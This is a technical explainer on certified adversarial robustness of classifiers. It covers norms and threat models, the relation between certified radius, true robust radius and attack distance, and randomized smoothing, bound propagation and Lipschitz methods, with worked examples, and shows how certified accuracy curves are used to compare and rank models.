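# Using certified robustness radii to choose among classifiers

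## True robust radius, certified radius and attack distance

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one label from a fixed set, such as "cat" or "truck" for a photograph. Most image classifiers today are neural networks that compute a score for every label and output the one with the highest score. In many of them, a change to the input too small for a person to notice can change the label. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and the change is called an adversarial perturbation. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) credits the discovery of this weakness to Biggio and colleagues and to Szegedy and colleagues, who found it independently.

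A certified radius is a proven distance around one input within which no perturbation can change the classifier's decision. Certification yields a number for every test input, so classifiers can be compared by these numbers. Whether the comparison is fair depends on how the certified radius relates to the true distance at which the classifier fails and to the distance at which an attack has made it fail.

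### Norms and threat models

A classifier's input can be treated as a list of numbers. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, is a list of 3,072 brightness values scaled between 0 and 1. A perturbation δ is a second list of the same length, which the attacker adds to the first. A norm measures the size of δ as a single number. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value. If an attacker changes only two values, one by 0.3 and the other by 0.4, the perturbation has an ℓ2 size of 0.5 and an ℓ∞ size of 0.4.

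The norm determines which inputs count as close. For an input with only two values, the points within a fixed ℓ2 distance form a disc, and those within a fixed ℓ∞ distance form a square. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, estimated the smallest perturbations that change an image network's label under several norms. They found that the perturbation spreads over all the pixels as the norm approaches ℓ∞ and gathers on a few pixels as it approaches ℓ1, the sum of the absolute changes.

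A threat model defines what an attacker may do. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) formally sets out the usual one, in which the attacker knows the network completely, may replace the input x with any point within distance ε of it under a chosen norm, and succeeds if the classifier gives that point any label other than the true one. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) explicitly adds that the attacker acts only after training and cannot change the training data or the network's parameters. Common settings for CIFAR-10 are ε = 2/255 and ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Brightness values are stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so these settings let each value change by up to two or eight steps. Some threat models don't involve a norm. In *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026), the inputs are documents and the attacker replaces words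 with synonyms.

### The three distances

The robust radius at an input is the true distance from that input to the nearest point that the classifier labels wrongly. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, write it, for a classifier f and an input x with true label y, in a form equivalent to this:

R(f; x, y) = inf { ‖x′ − x‖ : f(x′) ≠ y } if f(x) = y, and R(f; x, y) = 0 if f(x) ≠ y.

The second clause, which sets the radius to zero at misclassified inputs, is a convention that not everyone adopts. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, measure the distance to the nearest change of label, whether or not the original label is correct, and account for correctness separately. Without some such step, a classifier would get credit for stable errors because, as Brau and colleagues point out, a guarantee of stability at a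 misclassified input guarantees only that the answer stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Setting the radius to zero removes that credit, but a classifier that gives every input the same label still has an infinite robust radius wherever that label is correct. Two of the recurrent networks in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* became constant in this way during fine-tuning, and the share of documents certified for them equalled their clean accuracy, the share they labelled correctly with no attacker present.

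For a linear classifier, the robust radius has an exact formula. For example, a classifier with two-dimensional inputs might use the score s(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂, which has weight vector w = (3, 4) and offset b = 0. It outputs "positive" when the score is zero or more and "negative" otherwise. The point x = (1, 1), whose true label is positive, has a score of 7, so an attacker has to push the score below zero to change the output.

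Under the ℓ2 norm, w has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so a perturbation of length t can lower the score by at most 5t. The robust radius is therefore 7/5 = 1.4. The score falls fastest in the direction opposite to w. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the shortest step to the boundary as −s(x)w/‖w‖₂², which here is (−0.84, −1.12). This step leads to (0.16, −0.12), where the score is zero, and any longer step in the same direction changes the label.

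Under the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker can lower both values by t, which reduces the score by 3t + 4t = 7t. The robust radius is therefore 7/7 = 1, and the nearest boundary point is the origin. The classifier has a different robust radius at this input under each norm, and the best perturbation also differs. The step to the origin has Euclidean length √2 ≈ 1.414, slightly more than the ℓ2 radius of 1.4, while the shortest Euclidean step changes the second value by 1.12, more than the ℓ∞ radius of 1. In general, the radius is |w·x + b| divided by the ℓ2 norm of w for ℓ2 perturbations, and by the ℓ1 norm of w for ℓ∞ perturbations.

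A certified radius is a proven lower bound on the robust radius. In *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) presented their input-specific bounds as the first formal bounds of this kind. In the linear example, a valid bound can be smaller than the robust radius. Suppose we can prove only that the score changes by at most 10 per unit of Euclidean distance, twice the true maximum of 5. A score of 7 then cannot reach zero within a distance of 7/10, so 0.7 is a correct certified radius. The certification gap, the robust radius minus the certified radius, is 1.4 − 0.7 = 0.7.

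The attack distance is the size of the smallest successful perturbation an attack has found. A weak attack on the same classifier might change only the second value, which it would have to lower by just over 7/4 = 1.75 to succeed. At this input, the certified radius is 0.7, the robust radius is 1.4, and the attack distance is about 1.75.

That order holds at every correctly classified input, provided all three distances refer to the same classifier and the same norm. If a proof excludes every wrongly labelled point within distance c, the nearest such point lies no closer than c, so the certified radius cannot exceed the robust radius. If an attack exhibits a wrongly labelled point at distance a, the nearest one lies no farther away than a, so the robust radius cannot exceed the attack distance:

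certified radius ≤ robust radius ≤ attack distance.

An attack that finds no adversarial example gives no upper bound on the true robust radius. The model may be robust, or the search may have missed a better perturbation, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes.

The true robust radius of a neural network is usually impractical to compute. Deciding whether a network built from ReLU units (which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero) is robust to perturbations of a given size is an NP-complete problem, so no known algorithm solves all cases in reasonable time as networks grow. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, noted that an exact method could take hours on one input to a network with 300 hidden neurons. On small networks, their lower bounds were two to three times smaller than the exact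 distances but took less than a ten-thousandth of the time to compute. They also proved that, for a network with n neurons, no fast algorithm can guarantee to come within a factor of roughly ln n of the true ℓ1 radius unless P = NP, so the certification gap is partly due to the difficulty of the problem and not just to early software.

Attack distances can also overestimate the true robust radius, by an amount that depends on the attack. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured average perturbation size, relative to the length of the image vector, with three attacks on the same digit-recognition network. They obtained 0.20 with their own method, DeepFool, 0.25 with an older optimisation method and 1.0 with a quick one-step method. The choice of attack also changed the ranking of two large image networks. CaffeNet was harder to attack than GoogLeNet with DeepFool (0.0027 against 0.0019) but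 easier with the one-step method (0.035 against 0.047). Part of the reversal may come from how they scored the one-step method, using a single step size large enough to fool the network on 90% of images, but DeepFool's smaller distances are still the tighter upper bounds on the true radius.

### From distances to accuracies

Researchers summarize a classifier's robustness on a whole test set with one number by fixing a perturbation size r. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certified radius of at least r. Robust accuracy at radius r is the share it labels correctly under every perturbation of size up to r. Attacked accuracy at radius r is the share it still labels correctly after a given attack limited to size r.

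The order of the distances carries over. An input that counts towards certified accuracy comes with a proof that no perturbation up to size r succeeds, so it also counts towards robust accuracy. An input that counts towards robust accuracy has no successful perturbation for any attack to find, so it also counts towards attacked accuracy. Each group contains the one before it, and on the same test inputs

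certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ attacked accuracy.

The gap between the certified figure and the attack figure, which bound the true one, varies greatly. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 network to be easy to certify. At an ℓ∞ size of 2/255, its certified accuracy was 65.08% and its accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, was 68.39%, so its true robust accuracy must lie within that interval of about three percentage points. By contrast, for the ordinarily trained version of Mamba, a recurrent text model, in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, robust accuracy is known only to be between 0% and about 50%.

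Certified accuracy depends on the verification method as well as the classifier, just as attacked accuracy depends on the attack. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki and Adibi (2026) ran different verification programs on one network for handwritten digits. Attacks had shown that the network's robust accuracy was at most 48%. A fast, loose program certified 14% of the inputs. A slower program, tighter in principle, certified only 22% because it often failed to finish its calculation. Running the fast program first and the slow one on the remaining inputs certified 36%, although the network's robust accuracy was the same in every case.

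### Soundness and completeness

In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) call a certification method sound if no point within the radius it reports changes the label. They call it complete if any larger radius would include a point that does. In the linear example, every ℓ2 radius up to 1.4 is sound, but only 1.4 is both sound and complete. Any larger radius, such as 1.5, would be an error.

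Many programs check whether an input is robust at one fixed perturbation size ε instead of returning a radius. Li and colleagues describe the soundness and completeness of such methods in terms of diagnostic errors. A sound method never certifies an input that is not robust (a false positive), and a complete method never fails to certify one that is (a false negative). Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves robustness at size ε or finds a counterexample, so a binary search over ε can approximate the robust radius as closely as desired. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) accordingly treats complete verification as a faithful way to compare two networks. But its worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the network, so in practice most certified radii come from incomplete methods, which the next section describes.

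Incompleteness leaves every guarantee intact but understates robustness, and it may do so far more for one model than another. Unsoundness invalidates the guarantee. Jung and Szyller observe that a single counterexample inside a certified radius refutes it, whereas a reported accuracy under attack already allows for individual failures. Some methods are guaranteed to be sound only with high probability. The main example is randomized smoothing, which classifies by majority vote over many noisy copies of the input.

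Even when a proof is correct, a radius computed from it can be too large because computers round numbers. Jin and colleagues searched just inside computed radii for points that change the label. They found such points for more than half of the random linear classifiers they tried, even though the formula above is exact for linear classifiers, and in up to 15% of cases for a neural network on handwritten digits. Those rates apply when ordinary numerical software also measures the perturbation; under a stricter measurement they were lower but not zero. Subtracting a small safety margin from each radius does not reliably fix the problem, because the size of the error depends on the data and the model. Jin and colleagues instead propose interval arithmetic, which computes a range guaranteed to contain the true value.

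### The selection problem

The usual way to choose among trained classifiers is to take the one with the highest accuracy on a labelled test set, but this rule can mislead when the threat model includes an attacker. In a simulation in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026), classifiers learned from 400 observations, and a validation step chose how strongly each should smooth over neighbouring data. Choosing the amount of smoothing by performance under attack gave a lower error under attack than choosing it by ordinary performance, and the advantage grew with the size of the attack. For large neural networks, however, nobody can compute the worst-case error exactly, so the choice has to rest on certified radii, attacks or both.

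The choice also depends on whether the aim is to obtain the strongest proven guarantee or the model that is in fact hardest to attack. Brau and colleagues stress that robustness and the ability to prove it are logically independent, and the network of Melis and colleagues shows how the two aims can lead to different choices. They trained it with the help of a "teacher" network that reached 72.41% under AutoAttack, four points more than its student. But when they ran a complete verifier on the teacher, it could not certify any of the first ten inputs within 1,000 seconds each. The student is the clear choice for a proven guarantee. Which of the two is harder to attack remains open, because the teacher's robust accuracy could be well above the student's or far below it.

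## How certified radii are computed

To certify a radius, a method must show that no perturbation within it changes the classifier's prediction. There are too many perturbations to check one at a time. Müller, Serre and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* that if each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can stay the same or move up or down by one brightness step, there are 3³⁰⁷² possible images. Certification methods therefore cover all the perturbations with a single argument. Randomized smoothing uses a statistical estimate, bound propagation uses worst-case arithmetic through the network's layers, and Lipschitz methods use a limit on how fast the network's scores can change.

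### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing replaces a classifier with a majority vote. The original network, f, is the base classifier. The smoothed classifier, g, labels an input x by the answer that f gives most often when random noise is added to x. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, define it as

g(x) = the label c that maximises P( f(x + η) = c ), where η ~ N(0, σ²I).

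The noise η is Gaussian and independent for each input value, and its standard deviation σ is the noise level. Let A be the most common label and p_A the probability that f gives it. If p_A is above 1/2, then g keeps the label A under every perturbation with an ℓ2 size below

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because 90% of draws fall below 1.28.

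Cohen and colleagues prove the theorem by finding the base classifier f for which a perturbation does the most damage. A perturbation δ shifts the cloud of noisy copies by δ. We know only that f gives label A on some region containing a share p_A of the original cloud. The damage is greatest when that region contains as little of the shifted cloud as possible, so the worst region consists of the points where the ratio of the original cloud's density to the shifted cloud's density is highest. For two Gaussian clouds of equal width, this ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, and it falls steadily with that distance. The worst region is therefore everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.

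For that region to contain a share p_A of the original cloud, its boundary must lie at distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. The perturbation moves the centre of the cloud towards the boundary by ‖δ‖, which reduces the share to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

Label A keeps its majority as long as its worst-case share exceeds 1/2, which holds when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With p_A = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, a perturbation of size 0.3 can lower the share from 90% to about 75% at worst, and lowering it to 50% takes a perturbation of about 0.64.

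The argument holds for any base classifier f, including any neural network. The radius is also the largest that p_A alone can justify. For any larger perturbation, the linear base classifier from the proof has the same p_A, but its smoothed version changes its label. For the linear classifier s(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ at the point (1, 1), whose robust radius is 1.4, noise with σ = 0.5 gives p_A = Φ(2.8) ≈ 0.997, and the formula gives exactly 0.5 × 2.8 = 1.4. Smoothed neural networks are usually more robust than this worst case. Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed classifier for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found adversarial examples within 1.5 times the certified radius for 17% of the inputs and within twice the radius for 53%.

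#### From votes to a radius

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the certification procedure estimates it:

1. Run the base classifier on a small batch of noisy copies, typically 100, and take the most common label as the candidate A.
2. Run it on N fresh noisy copies, typically 100,000, and count how many receive label A.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p_A from that count. The calculation has a probability of at most α, typically 0.001, of producing a bound above the true p_A.
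4. If the bound is above 1/2, return label A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

Step 2 needs fresh copies because the winning label may have won the small vote partly by luck, and counting the same votes again would inflate the estimate. Step 3 usually uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the value of p_A at which a count at least as high as the one observed would occur with probability α.

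Suppose that σ = 0.5, N = 100,000 and α = 0.001, and that 90,000 of the copies receive label A. The lower bound on p_A is then about 0.897 and the certified radius about 0.63, slightly less than the 0.64 that an exact p_A of 0.9 would give. If all 100,000 copies agree, the bound is α^(1/N) = 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993. Φ⁻¹ of this number is about 3.81, and the certified radius is about 1.9. The same calculation for other values of N gives:

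| Noisy copies (N) | Radius with 90% agreement | Radius with full agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.61 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.63 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.64 | 2.17 |

With N = 100,000 and α = 0.001, no input can receive a radius above about 3.8σ, even if all its noisy copies get the same label. A constant classifier has an infinite robust radius, but with σ = 0.25 the procedure would report only 0.95. Zero certified accuracy beyond 3.8σ therefore reflects this cap and is not evidence that the model is weak there. In the plots of Cohen and colleagues, certified accuracy declines gradually with radius, then falls abruptly to zero at the cap. Using ten times as many copies raises the cap by only about 0.5σ. Changing N can also change which of two models has the higher average radius, because additional copies increase the radius much more for near-unanimous inputs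 than for inputs with 90% agreement.

The procedure abstains when it cannot show that A has a majority. At N = 100,000, this happens if A receives less than about 50.5% of the votes. An input on which the procedure abstains doesn't count towards certified accuracy, although g may be correct and stable there. If A has a probability of 45% and the runner-up 30%, g clearly outputs A, but the procedure treats all the other labels as a single opponent with 55%. The general form of the theorem uses the runner-up's probability p_B as well:

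R = (σ/2)( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ).

With σ = 0.5, this gives a radius of about 0.10 in the example. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) explain in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* that the simpler form is easier to use because the general form needs confidence bounds on several probabilities at once. Each of these bounds has to be stricter to keep the total risk at α. For the 1,000 labels of ImageNet, the standard correction divides α by 1,000. The paper's method groups unlikely labels together, so it computes fewer bounds and can divide α by a smaller number.

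#### What smoothing certifies, and at what cost

The certified radius applies only to the smoothed classifier, and the base classifier may have adversarial examples well inside it. A deployed smoothed classifier has to estimate its vote by sampling. Cohen and colleagues use a prediction routine that needs far fewer copies than certification does and abstains if the vote is too close. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of inputs with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this with a perturbation slightly smaller than R, which may push label A's share down to just over half, where the routine will often abstain even though g itself still outputs A.

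Smoothing works only if the base classifier recognises noisy images, which networks trained on clean images often fail to do. Cohen and colleagues therefore added noise to the training images. A more recent alternative places a denoiser in front of an existing classifier, and the two together form the base classifier. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses diffusion models, which are image generators that work by removing noise, as denoisers.

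The guarantee is probabilistic. With α = 0.001, each certification has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius that is too large, so the expected number of such errors in a test set of 10,000 images is at most ten. Certification is also slow because every image requires 100,000 runs of the network. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image for a 110-layer network on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, and 110 seconds per ImageNet image for a 50-layer network. At that speed, the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 take about 42 hours, and on ImageNet they certified only 500 images. Newer methods are faster. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), for example, replaces much of the sampling with an analytic approximation and reports a speed-up of nearly ten times.

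Randomized smoothing applies to any network that its user has the compute to run many times per input. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of their ImageNet sample at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0, choosing the best noise level for each radius. More noise allows larger certified radii but lowers ordinary accuracy. Noise at σ = 0.25 gave the best result at radius 0.5 and left an ordinary accuracy of 67%, but it could not certify any radius above 0.95. The best result at radius 3.0 needed σ = 1.0, which reduced ordinary accuracy to 44%. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) still describes smoothing as the approach that scales to larger datasets and models.

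### Bound propagation and complete verification

Bound propagation certifies the network itself, without noise or voting. For a chosen perturbation size ε, it computes, layer by layer, a range that contains each neuron's value for every input within ε of the original. If the true label's score exceeds every other score across these ranges, the input is robust at size ε. Perturbation size is usually measured in the ℓ∞ norm, which lets each input value vary independently by up to ε.

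A small network shows how this works. It has two inputs, two ReLU units and a margin m, the score of the true label minus the score of its only rival:

a₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), a₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), m = a₁ − a₂ + 1.

At the input (0.5, 0), both units output 0.5 and the margin is 1. The network makes an error when m is negative.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, keeps only a minimum and a maximum for each quantity. For ε = 0.2, x₁ lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and x₂ between −0.2 and 0.2, so both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between 0.1 and 0.9. The ReLU units leave these positive values unchanged. The margin is therefore at least 0.1 − 0.9 + 1 = 0.2, which proves robustness at this radius. For ε = 0.4, the sum and the difference both range from −0.3 to 1.3, and each unit outputs between 0 and 1.3. The lower bound on the margin is 0 − 1.3 + 1 = −0.3, so the method cannot prove robustness at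 this radius.

The network is robust at ε = 0.4, but the interval calculation can't prove it because it combines the smallest a₁ with the largest a₂, and no single input produces both. Getting a₁ = 0 requires x₁ ≤ 0.4, whereas a₂ = 1.3 requires x₁ = 0.9. Because the intervals don't account for both units depending on the same x₁, the method can't certify robustness here once ε reaches 0.25.

#### Linear bounds

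Tighter methods bound each neuron by linear functions of the earlier ones, which preserves such connections. The output of a ReLU unit is never less than its input, so a₁ ≥ x₁ + x₂. For an upper bound on a₂ at ε = 0.4, draw a straight line over the graph of the ReLU function, from height 0 at the input −0.3 to height 1.3 at the input 1.3. Its slope is 1.3/1.6 = 0.8125, so a₂ ≤ 0.8125(x₁ − x₂ + 0.3). Substituting both bounds into the margin gives

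m ≥ 0.1875x₁ + 1.8125x₂ + 0.75625.

The right-hand side has a minimum of 0.05 over the permitted inputs, at x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = −0.4. This minimum is positive, so the network is robust at ε = 0.4. The same calculation certifies robustness for every ε below about 0.417.

In a deep network, the substitution continues backwards through the layers until only the inputs remain. According to Müller and colleagues, this procedure loses precision at ReLU units whose input can be either positive or negative, such as both units in the example at ε = 0.4. Layers that only add and multiply by fixed weights cause no loss, and neither do ReLU units whose input always has the same sign. By running the substitutions in parallel on a graphics processor, Müller and colleagues proved the robustness of a 34-layer network with about a million neurons in roughly 34.5 milliseconds.

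#### Branch and bound

At ε = 0.45, the linear method gives a lower bound of −0.10 and fails again. A complete verifier can continue by splitting the problem into cases according to the sign of a ReLU unit's input. If x₁ − x₂ is zero or more, then a₂ equals x₁ − x₂ exactly, and

m ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) + 1 = 2x₂ + 1 ≥ 0.1.

If x₁ − x₂ is negative, a₂ is zero and m is at least 1. The margin is positive in both cases, which completes the proof. This technique is called branch and bound. A single split is enough for every ε below 0.5. Above 0.5, the verifier can find a counterexample. For ε = 0.55, the input (0.5, −0.55) gives a₁ = 0, a₂ = 1.05 and m = −0.05. The robust radius is therefore 0.5, and interval bounds can certify only half of it.

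A binary search turns the verifier's yes-or-no results into a radius. Suppose the verifier has found a counterexample at ε = 0.6. The search next tests 0.3 and 0.45, where the verifier proves robustness, then 0.525, where it finds a counterexample, and then 0.4875, where it proves robustness. After these four calls, the robust radius must lie between 0.4875 and 0.525, and 0.4875 is a valid certified radius. Each further call halves the remaining interval. The search also works with incomplete methods, but a failure to prove robustness then doesn't show whether the true radius is above or below the tested ε.

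Splitting on k units can produce up to 2ᵏ cases, so a good verifier needs tight bounds that settle most of them early. The leading program, α,β-CROWN, tunes the slopes of its linear bounds for each problem and works on many cases in parallel on a graphics processor. It won the 2025 and 2026 verification competitions, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

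Even this program often runs out of time. One set of problems in the 2026 competition came from six image networks whose developers had used certified training, which makes a network easier to certify. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 checks and failed to finish 2,994 of them. The failures were unevenly spread, as two of the networks for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 show:

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unfinished checks |
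|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

Each unfinished check could pass or fail, so the standard network's robust accuracy lies between 66.04% and 72.62%, and the wide network's between 60.28% and 74.61%. The standard network has the higher proven minimum, but the wide network may still be more robust. The verifier would need more time to determine which is.

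A certificate from bound propagation or complete verification is deterministic, so it has no sampling error, but it still depends on correct software. In the same competition, the organisers recorded 94 results from the fourth-placed program as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Network size also limits these methods. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that time and memory requirements grow with the network, and that the methods usually need a special training process. The competition's residual networks for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, two mid-sized image collections, had between 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters. Its two vision transformers for classifying CIFAR-10 images, which belong to the family of architectures behind most large models today, had fewer than 80,000. The competition also included a network with 138 million parameters, but some of its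 problems allowed the attacker to change only a single pixel.

### Lipschitz bounds

A third approach limits how fast the network's scores can change anywhere. Let F(x) be the list of scores that the network computes for input x. The network has Lipschitz constant L, under the ℓ2 norm, if

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖₂ ≤ L‖x − x′‖₂ for all inputs x and x′.

A perturbation of size t can thus move the list of scores by at most Lt. To change the label, it has to close the margin M between the highest score and the next highest. The most efficient way is to lower one score and raise the other by equal amounts. If each changes by d, the margin shrinks by 2d, while the list of scores moves by only √2·d. The margin can therefore shrink by at most √2·L per unit of perturbation, and the certified radius is

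R = M / (√2·L).

If L is 1 and the two highest scores are 2.3 and 0.9, the margin is 1.4 and the radius is 1.4/√2, or about 0.99. For other norms, a different factor replaces √2, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) covers the general case.

Once L is known, certifying an input takes a single run of the network and no search. The certificate is deterministic and applies to the network itself. The hard part is finding a value of L that is both valid and small. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers always gives a valid value. In the small ReLU network above, the first layer stretches every change in the input by exactly √2, the ReLU units stretch nothing, and the final subtraction adds at most another factor of √2, so the product is 2. The margin m is already a difference between two scores, so the formula needs no further √2. It gives an ℓ2 radius of 1/2, which happens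 to be the exact robust radius.

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is often far larger than the network's true constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first value and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they change nothing, so their true constant is 1, but each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4. With ten such pairs of layers, the certified radius would be about a million times too small.

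Developers avoid this problem by building networks in which every layer has a constant of at most 1. They often use orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing its length, so that the product of the layer constants stays close to the true value. Training must also encourage large margins. Brau and colleagues point out that the certified radii will otherwise be correct but close to zero. A typical training objective penalises any margin smaller than √2·L·ε for a target radius ε.

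Because of these restrictions, most Lipschitz networks long had 32 million parameters or fewer. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reached two billion by adjusting orthogonal matrices directly during training and by replacing convolutions, the usual way of combining neighbouring pixels, with shifts of the image. On ImageNet, one of its largest models had a certified accuracy of 41.2% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 (about 0.14) and an ordinary accuracy of 57.0%. Another, trained separately, had a certified accuracy of 22.4% at a radius of 1 and an ordinary accuracy of 41.0%. Randomized smoothing had reached a certified accuracy of 37% at radius 1 in 2019, but on a sample of 500 images and with a probabilistic guarantee.

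This method does not work for standard transformers. Their attention layers multiply parts of the input by one another, so they have no finite Lipschitz constant, just as x² has none because its slope grows without limit. Modified versions of attention do have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer that anyone has certified this way at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

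Smoothing gets around this obstacle by supplying a Lipschitz bound. Cohen and colleagues note that their theorem also follows from a later result that, for any base classifier, Φ⁻¹(p_A) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of ℓ2 distance. Where p_A is 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 1.28, so it cannot fall to zero, the point at which A loses its majority, within a distance of 1.28σ. The original proof gives the same certified radius. Adding noise therefore puts a known limit on how fast even a transformer's smoothed version can change, but certification requires many runs per input and has a small chance of error.

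## Certified accuracy curves and when one model beats another at every radius

Once every test input has a certified radius, counting gives the certified accuracy at any radius. Suppose model A misclassifies one of five test inputs and has certified radii of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 on the other four. Its certified accuracy is 80% at radii up to 0.2, 60% from there to 0.5, 20% from there to 0.9, and zero beyond that. Plotted against the radius, these values form a certified accuracy curve, which can only step down as the radius grows. The curve starts at the model's ordinary accuracy or, for randomized smoothing, at the share of inputs that the model labels correctly without abstaining. Wang and colleagues call the height of the same curve astuteness when it is drawn from true robust radii, and note that measuring it requires a certified lower bound on those radii.

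Randomized smoothing returns a radius for each input, so one round of certification gives the whole curve. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) uses randomized smoothing this way to report certified accuracy at any radius. A program that checks one fixed perturbation size needs a separate round of checks for each point on the curve.

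A curve should describe a single model. In randomized smoothing, each noise level produces a different smoothed classifier, so the ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues at radii 0.5 and 3.0, for example, belong to different models' curves. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026), which certifies predicted angles instead of labels, keeps each curve to one model by fixing one noise level for each method, such as the level whose curve has the largest area under it.

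The curve should also count every test input. At a radius of 0.15 pixels, the new method in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* gave correct, certified predictions for 95% of the test set, and an older method did so for 2%. But both methods were correct on nearly 100% of the inputs they certified, so a comparison restricted to certified inputs would show a tie. *RRISE* (2026) plots separate curves for borderline inputs, those with an estimated p_A between 0.5 and 0.75. These curves help diagnose a method, but they cannot rank models, because each model has its own set of borderline inputs.

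### Dominance and crossing

One model dominates another if its certified accuracy curve is at least as high as the other's at every radius. Suppose model B also misclassifies one of the five inputs and has certified radii of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 on the rest, while model C classifies all five correctly with a certified radius of 0.3 on each.

| Radius | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
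| 0.1 | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 0% | 0% |

Model A dominates model B, meaning that its certified accuracy is at least as high at every radius. When both models have the same number of test inputs, we can check this by sorting each model's radii and comparing the two lists place by place. A's radii are 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, and none is smaller than the radius in the same place in B's list, which is 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. Any summary that treats all inputs alike and never falls when a radius grows, such as the mean, the median or the certified accuracy at a chosen radius, must therefore be at least as high for A as for B. A can still do worse than B on a particular input, since B's radius of 0.6 may belong to the input that A misclassifies.

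The curves for models A and C cross. C has higher certified accuracy at every radius up to 0.3 and A has higher certified accuracy from there to 0.9, so which model is better depends on the radius. The threat model determines which radius to use. If the attacker can make perturbations up to size r, only certified accuracy at r matters, because it already covers all smaller perturbations. If r is uncertain but one model's curve is higher throughout the plausible range, that model is better across the range. Otherwise, someone has to decide how much weight to give each radius, and comparing mean radii is one way to do that.

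Certified accuracy curves cross in practice. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), the language model LLaMA3 classifies network traffic with the noise level σ set to either 0.5 or 1.0. The σ = 0.5 version has higher certified accuracy at small radii (79% against 67% at radius 0.05, and 75% against 65% at 0.15), but the σ = 1.0 version has the larger median radius (0.958 against 0.762). The procedure uses only 200 noisy copies per input, which caps the certified radius at about 1.83σ, or about 0.91 when σ = 0.5. More than half of the certificates with σ = 1.0 may exceed that radius. Certifying with more copies would raise both curves at large radii and could move the crossing point.

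### Reversals on CIFAR-10

Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, showed early on that the choice of radius can reverse a ranking. They looked at 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading machine-learning conferences. Twelve reported results at a single perturbation size, and only five examined a wide range of sizes. Three of those five were about randomized smoothing.

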